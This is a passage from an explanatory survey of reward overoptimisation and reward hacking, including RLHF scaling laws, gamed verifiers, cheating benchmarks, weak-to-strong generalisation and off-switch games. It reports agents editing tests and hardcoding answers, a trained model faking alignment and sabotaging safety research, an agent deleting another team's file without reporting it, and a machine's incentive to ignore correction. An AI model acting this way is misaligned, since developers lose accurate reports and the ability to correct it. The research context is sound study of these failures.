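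The stand-in, called the gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was labelled as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a chatbot against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with the gold model.

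They used both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged but has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured the distance d from the original chatbot, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score:

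best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the change in gold score since the start, in standard deviations. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and found that it also held in tests with n up to 60,000.

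The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at a distance of 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the gold score there has risen by one standard deviation. At a distance of 4, which would take about 24 million answers, the chosen answer is on average no better than the chatbot's first attempt.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest change in β can move the peak a long way. Larger proxy reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

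Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both, although the larger chatbot started out better and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

RLHF's usual penalty on distance from the original chatbot didn't improve the curve either. It had the same effect as ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

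Developers can also collect new labels during training and fit a new reward model to them. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting training into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. With four rounds, the gold score at the distance where it previously peaked would be 2.4 times as high. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

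### What the gold model leaves out

In this experiment the gold model's score was the true goal by definition, so the curves show what happens when a proxy predicts the labels imperfectly, but not what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of the second problem, because the thumbs-up ratings came from real users but were still a poor guide to what people wanted. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of models and may have shared blind spots, which would make the proxies look safer than they would be with human judges.

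*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit the results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. But a model, in this case GPT-4, again judged the answers in place of people.

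Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to stop fitting once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models they studied were too weak to do. Current agents can edit files, run programs and search the internet, so they can get a high score in many more ways than by writing an answer that a reward model overrates.

### Bad metrics, bad measurements and tampering

If a company scores its taxis only on punctuality, the metric is faulty, and the company would have to rewrite it because a more accurate clock won't make the taxis safer. If it scores them on collisions but the sensor misses light impacts, the metric may be reasonable, but the measurement is faulty and the company would have to buy a better sensor. If a taxi's software can switch the sensor off, the agent can alter the measurement however good the metric and the sensor are, so the company would have to prevent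 the software from controlling the sensor.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. An agent could write a program that just returned the expected answers to the known test cases. This exploits a faulty measurement, since the tests are meant to show whether the program works on any input. An agent could also edit the test files, which alters the measurement. The paper reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by all three commercial agents it tested.

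Some cases are harder to classify as reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a benchmark in which agents have to fix old bugs in open-source software. Newer versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent can look up the answer. A fix found this way does repair the bug, so it should pass the tests. That may be fine for someone who wants working software, but the result doesn't measure the agent's programming skill.

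In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking by what the model exploits. A model can exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts that lead to the right final answer, exploit a judge's blind spots, or change the tests and tools around it. They expect models to move towards the later kinds as they become more capable. The list can help locate a fault, but a model doesn't have to go through it in order, because one that can edit its tests may find that easier than exploiting a judge's blind spots.

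### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a faulty metric on purpose. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward for sounding like a lawyer:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The program expressed each quantity in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at 3 in either direction. Correct answers earned nothing extra. The researchers then tested the model on 320 other questions.

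| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, share of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model almost never answered yes or no. It is unclear whether its legal reasoning changed. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20%, but the model gave only five answers after training.

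Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, but the token limit may be a simpler explanation. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the verdict at the end. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or just to write too much. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this.

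They also give a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. The proof assumes that a verdict doesn't affect the three features, so a long response receives the same reward with or without one. Abstaining scores higher only because some responses with verdicts are short. The reward itself therefore neither favors nor penalizes answers, but the length limit creates a reason to leave them out. Grading answers as right or wrong, by contrast, encourages guessing.

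Length increased the most relative to its normal variation, although it had the smallest weight in the formula. The part of the metric that the model exploited therefore depended on ease as well as weight, and writing more is easy. The model also cited more cases. Every case name the researchers extracted from one set of its responses passed an automatic check of its form, but that check can't show that a case exists, which would require looking it up in a database.

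This demonstrated what a bad reward can do. The size of the collapse does not indicate how badly commercial models are likely to fail, because no sensible developer would train a legal assistant without rewarding correct answers.

### When a verifier passes failed work

Most developers do reward correct answers, but their verifiers make mistakes. How much this matters depends on whether the model can influence the mistakes. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a share a of failed attempts and wrongly fails a share b of successful ones, at random. If the model succeeds with probability p, its average reward is

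(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the average reward rises with the success rate p, so the training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. With a = 0.17 and b = 0.10, raising the success rate from 40% to 50% raises the average reward by 7.3 points instead of 10.

Now suppose the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. It passes every success and 60% of the failures that end with a confident confirmation, but no other failures. An agent that succeeds half of the time and always ends with a confident confirmation has an average reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and admits its failures averages only 0.7, so training on this verifier would favour the worse agent.

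A model used as a judge can pass work that failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) examined a model that judged customer-service agents from transcripts. An agent might identify the customer, explain its plan and finish with a polished confirmation, even though the booking had produced an error. With a standard prompt, the judge passed 17.3% of failed runs. With a rubric that the researchers had refined against known outcomes, it passed 11.5%.

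That improvement is only three runs, so it is weak evidence for the new rubric. We also can't use the 17.3% to predict what would happen in training, because the agents had not learned from the judge's scores. In the example above, if 29% of an untrained agent's failures ended with a confident confirmation, the verifier would pass about 17% of its failures. If the agent then learned to end every response that way, the verifier would pass 60% of its failures.

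The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues did include training, and the weak judge's errors grew in this way. Developers who measure a verifier's accuracy only once, before training, can therefore badly underestimate its errors.

### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to exploit one verifier may also learn to exploit others. The forum post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested this with artificial tasks, each a single prompt that described the task, the reward calculation and the available commands. Models finetuned on examples of mild cheating on some tasks also cheated more on new ones.

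In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that came from the company's own training and that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat. In tests of other behaviour, it also sometimes faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage AI safety research, although the reward had not directly encouraged any of this. Safety training with ordinary conversations then improved its behaviour in conversations, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

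When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The reward was the same with or without this statement, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. Anthropic's interpretation is that a model normally associates cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

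Wang and colleagues propose instead that training on shortcuts teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Both explanations could be partly true, but the effect of the prompt favours Anthropic's, because a model with permission to cheat still has to attend to the evaluator.

Because the researchers had told the model how to cheat, the study doesn't show how often a model would discover such methods by itself. Giving the model permission to cheat also doesn't fix the metric. Its code still passes tests it should fail, so a developer who wants working programs has to fix the tests too.

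### How researchers count cheating

Measurements of how often models cheat can also be wrong. Gabor and colleagues tried three methods of detecting cheating by coding agents: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model as judge, and automatic detection of edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses an automatic monitor to review everything the model did. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

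*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The method covers only these planted loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly offers agents natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function that affects the evaluation. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor that looks only for admissions of wrongdoing would miss such cases.

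### Current cheating rates

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
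| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and the uncertainty is considerable. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but uncertainty of that size can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

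The averages also don't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. Someone who used it mainly for tasks like that one would see it cheat much more often than other users would.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Two models with the same cheating rate could therefore have quite different faults, and a developer would need a breakdown of the results to know whether to rewrite instructions, improve a verifier or restrict access.

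Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

### What the differences between models can show

The rates in the table range from 0.8% to 62.8%, which suggests that models trained by reinforcement learning don't all end up cheating at similar rates. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", where the bottleneck is the loss of detail when people's aims become a score. Every developer in the table trains on such scores, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The loss of detail may make cheating possible, but it can't by itself explain why one model cheats so much more than another.

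Cheating rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A company's general attitude to safety therefore cannot fully explain the results.

Every leading model tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI says that cheating depends substantially on the details of a model's training, including alignment training, "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

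But neither set of tests can show which details matter. The models differ in size, pretraining data, rewards, verifiers and safety training, and companies publish little about most of these. A low rate could mean that a developer repaired its verifiers, penalised the cheating it found, or trained on scenarios that resemble the test. It could also mean that the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or that it was capable enough to finish the tasks honestly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ in a single respect, as Anthropic did with the wording of its prompt.

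Changing a model's circumstances is much easier than retraining it, and can greatly affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

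Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems where the record was empty. The share of agents that cheated again was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that chooses a model for its low cheating rate would also need to test it in a team, and to remove rejected attempts to cheat from any record other agents can read.

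## Whether behaviour can be better or worse than the metric

People often say that an AI system can be no better than the metric it optimises. A testable version is that a system that fully optimises a metric does only as well on the true goal as the metric's top-scoring behaviour. If a taxi company scores its cars only on punctuality, and the most punctual way to drive is reckless, a perfectly optimised taxi will drive recklessly.

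This version is true almost by definition, though when several behaviours tie for the top score, the system could end up with the best or the worst of them. But it applies only to systems that reach the top score. Lower-scoring behaviour can be worse, or it can be better, as in Gans's three-answer example, where quality peaked under moderate optimisation pressure.

An imperfect metric can also have a top-scoring behaviour that is exactly right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always off by the same constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output as the true reward would, so picking the top-scoring answer from a larger and larger set can't cause a systematic decline in true reward. The article also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover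 as optimisation pressure grows.

### Holding optimisation back

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a starting model. Marklund and colleagues use the same kind of objective to study how much a poor proxy can help:

λ × (average proxy reward) − (distance from the starting policies)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before it knows anything about its environment or its designers' wishes. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on how much information a proxy contains about the true reward, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ make the agent better than it was at the start. The main condition is that the starting policies have some chance of differing in true value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, because the pressure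 must be neither too low nor too high.

We can see why when λ is very small. As in RLHF, optimisation multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × proxy score). To a first approximation, the average true value changes by λ times the covariance between the proxy scores and the true values. The covariance is positive if policies with higher proxy scores tend to be better, even if the tendency is slight and the top-scoring policy is terrible.

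The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not every poor proxy helps. If the covariance is negative, even slight pressure makes the agent worse. The theorem also doesn't show designers how to find the right λ.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. Such a limit protects against a bad proxy but also reduces the benefit of a good one.

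A penalty on the average distance can still allow a large increase in a rare disaster. Suppose the starting model causes a disaster in one of every million attempts. Raising that chance to 1 in 10, while leaving everything else in proportion, gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06

which is less than the divergence from picking the best of eight answers.

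Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* proposes a limit that prevents this. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans a careful employee might make, ranks them by the metric, and picks at random from the top share q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't be more than 1/q times the original. This holds for any kind of harm, even one nobody thought to measure. With a q of 0.35, which gives about the same divergence of 1.06, the chance of the disaster would be at most about 3 in a million.

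Best-of-n sampling has a comparable guarantee, because picking the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely. Both guarantees are only as good as the starting distribution, and both weaken when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If a quantiliser with a q of one half chooses each of 20 steps separately, it can make a particular sequence of steps about a million times as likely.

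### Knowledge that the labels lack

A model may also do better than its metric because it already knows things that the metric leaves out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success was

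gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work badly for models that people can't reliably evaluate.

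Random errors in labels are easy to overcome, as are a verifier's random mistakes. If a teacher picks the wrong one of two classes 30% of the time, a student with unlimited data will give the right class a probability of 0.7 and so pick it every time. This is consistent with the claim that the metric caps behaviour, because the right class still scores best.

Systematic errors are harder to overcome, and the errors of weak models are partly systematic. A student that fitted a weak teacher's labels perfectly on every possible input would copy all of the teacher's errors. To do better than the teacher, it has to depart from the labels in some of the places where they are wrong. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this mathematically for two simple image networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but training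 for too long can make it worse again.

Training doesn't always have to stop early for a student to differ from its teacher on new inputs. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and a student that both use linear regression and have the same capacity. The student fully optimises its training loss by fitting all its examples exactly, but it has too few of them to reproduce the teacher.

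Later methods try to identify which labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal state whether a label is correct, then trains the student on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. This requires some correctly labelled examples. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days.

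One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78% of the gap, treats each label as evidence. Suppose the strong model initially gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one, and a teacher that is right 70% of the time labels B as better. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, so A still has a 63% chance. The student trains on that probability and not on the teacher's label. (The actual method also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example.)

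When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, it improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been noise. The strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The 97% also needs some caution, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to select random seeds that happened to score well. On the maths and coding tasks, the agents found shortcuts that used neither the teacher nor the student's knowledge, such as assuming that the most frequent answer to a problem was correct. The researchers therefore used those tasks only to test whether methods from the main search transferred to them. The best method transferred, while another worked in maths but not in coding.

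### Random rewards

The labels in these experiments were at least partly right. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards that contained no information about the right answer. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500 before this training, and varied what earned a reward.

| What earned a point | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
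|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

If a coin toss sets the reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so we can't use the claim that the metric caps how good behaviour can be to predict what the system will do.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these problems right, compared with 28.0% of those it answered in words alone. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its solutions. If its accuracy with each approach had stayed the same, this change would have raised its overall accuracy to about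 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

Making the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards also mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage even with Qwen.

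It is still unclear why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so random rewards raise and lower the probability of each kind of answer equally on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much more likely a token can become in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, which may favour what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the reliable gains disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance.

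In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that this bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, so it is disputed whether random rewards fail on other models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck.

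Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it never did so on a newer test. On new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, only correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same sign of memorisation in the later Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

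Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also observed gains on newly generated problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. In each of two comparisons, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version improved by 0.6 points on average and the later one by 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The difference within each comparison must therefore come from the model being trained.

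In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. The accuracy of a still later version of OLMo-2 on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

The highest figures come from the best of many runs. Researchers identify the best run by checking its answers, so the selection uses information about correctness that the training did not. The average gains are better evidence of what random rewards do, and they were positive but much smaller, even though one run in the first experiment reached 80%.

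*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the explanation unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. The effect may also depend on the task, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested. But in all these accounts, the useful behaviour came from the model and not from the reward. So a developer can't conclude that a reward was good just because the model improved during training. Comparing the reward with a random one, preferably on new problems and with several models, would be a better test.

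### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers could also build a system that doesn't take its objective literally. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about the reward they would have wanted. It assumes that they checked the written reward in certain test environments and found that it led to good behaviour there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a possible true reward r, given a written reward w, is proportional to

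P(r) × P(w | r)

The second factor is larger when the behaviour that w produces in the test environments would score well according to r.

Suppose the taxi company subtracts 1 point per minute and tests its cars in a city with gravel roads but no ice. The written reward has no penalty for either. A trip over gravel takes 10 minutes, and a detour takes 15. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance that the company dislikes gravel enough to subtract 20 points for it. If so, the trip over gravel would be worth −30 and the detour −15, and the company would probably have noticed and added a penalty. If the chance of writing a reward is proportional to e^(0.2 × true score), the company would omit the penalty about 5% of the time if gravel is bad and 73% of the time if it is harmless. The chance that gravel is bad falls from 50% to about 6%.

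The tests provide no evidence about whether ice should be penalised, because the city had no ice and a penalty would have made no difference. If the agent initially assigned a 10% probability to a 1,000-point penalty for ice, that probability is unchanged. A shortcut over ice would save 5 minutes, but the expected penalty of 100 points outweighs the time saved, so the agent takes the longer route. An agent that maximised the reward exactly as written would drive over the ice.

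This works only if the designers actually tested the reward and the agent recognises ice as something new. It would fail if a classifier labelled ice as wet asphalt. An agent that is very cautious about everything unfamiliar could also become useless, since no two trips are quite the same.

An assistance game extends the idea from one written reward to everything a person does. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016. A person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn it from the person's instructions, choices and corrections. The machine can benefit from asking a question because the answer may improve its later actions.

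A related model, the off-switch game, shows why such a machine might let people stop it. Suppose the machine believes an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine proposes the action and the person allows it only when the action is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse than acting alone.

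People also make mistakes. If the machine assigns a 90% probability to the action being good, acting immediately is worth 7 points and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so the machine does better by ignoring the person when e is above about 18%. A machine that is certain of the goal gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. The incentive to accept correction therefore depends on the machine remaining uncertain about the goal and estimating that people are usually right.

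These methods also need a model of how people's choices relate to their goals. They normally assume that a person has a stable goal and acts on it fairly consistently, but most responses to Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire were inconsistent. If the model of the person is wrong, or if the machine's list of possible rewards omits the true one, more observations can make the machine confident in the wrong goal. It may then resist correction. Ryan Carey examined this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

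Such a system still maximises a number, its expected reward given its beliefs. The cap claim applies to that number, so the designers still have to get the initial beliefs and the model of human behaviour right, but they no longer have to anticipate ice.

### Worse behaviour from a sound metric

A system can also do worse than the behaviour that scores best on its metric, even if the metric is exactly right. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why training misses the optimum. Each corresponds to a different error, measured by the loss over every case the system might face.

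Suppose the best possible pedestrian detector has a loss of 0.10. The best network of the chosen size has a loss of 0.14, so the approximation error is 0.04. The network that fits the training images most closely has a loss of 0.20 on all images, so the estimation error is 0.06. The company stops training early and gets a network with a loss of 0.17, so the optimisation error is −0.03 and the three errors add up to 0.07.

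The optimisation error can be negative, as it is here, because stopping training early can produce a network that fits the sample less well but does better on new cases. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, which is true of the approximation and estimation errors, and of the total, but not of the optimisation error.

Estimation error can change what a system appears to aim for. Maier and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs. It may learn to associate foliage with insects, and then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. The labels were all correct, but they fitted both a rule that detects insects and a rule that detects foliage.

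The same thing can happen with a reward. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to play a simple video game in which it got a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles but was pursuing the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The reward had always been correct, but during training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same score.

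### Reward as a shaping force

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that we should not expect a trained agent to want reward. In the policy gradient, reward is a multiplier that the training program applies after the agent has acted, and it strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the action. A robot that earns points for picking up litter might come to care about litter, tidy rooms or the approval of the person watching, rather than about maximising its points.

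Turner uses this to question a common prediction that a capable agent would seize control of its own reward. If a taxi has never altered its reward counter, it has never been rewarded for doing so, and no update has strengthened that behaviour. A taxi whose goal is its passengers' welfare might even avoid altering the counter, because it could predict that the resulting updates would change that goal.

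This is a good description of how the training works. It also fits Anthropic's experiment, in which permission to cheat removed most of a model's other misconduct even though the reward stayed the same. But it doesn't settle which aims a model will learn. When a verifier often passes bad work, training favours models that attend to the verifier over models that attend to the task, and language models can read about verifiers and rewards before they receive any reward. The coding agents that edited their test files behaved much as a reward-seeking agent would, whatever their aims were. Turner's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that reward-seeking is inevitable than to think it is unlikely.

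If Turner is right, a model can behave better than its metric when cheating would score highest but the model has learned to do the intended task. It can also behave worse, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a bad teacher

RLHF adds another source of error because the reward model is itself trained. Developers usually check its accuracy on comparisons it has not seen. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove that this check can be misleading. For a fixed data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any level of error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model with that error can lead to a bad policy.

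Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 answers correctly and overrates the other by 10 points. Its average error is 0.01. Suppose also that the best ordinary answer is worth 5 points and the overrated one is worth −3. The reward model gives the bad answer a 7, so full optimisation selects it. The bad answer would need to be overrated by more than 8 points to win, so an average error below 0.008 would have ruled this out. If the bad answer were ten times as rare in the data, the average error would have to be below 0.0008. Fluri and colleagues show that a penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove the problem in general.

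Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite way, when a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Suppose a chatbot writes answers A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, so it wrongly ranks C above B.

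In the basic policy gradient, the first push towards A is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 1/3 × 0.01 with the accurate reward model and 1/3 × 0.5, or 50 times as much, with the less accurate one. With the same learning rate and a limited number of steps, the less accurate reward model would therefore produce the better chatbot. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores vary too little across the answers the chatbot tends to write. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

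Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would remove most of the difference in this example. A's advantage would be 1.22 with the accurate reward model and 1.40 with the other. But the division would also magnify any random noise in the accurate model's closely spaced scores.

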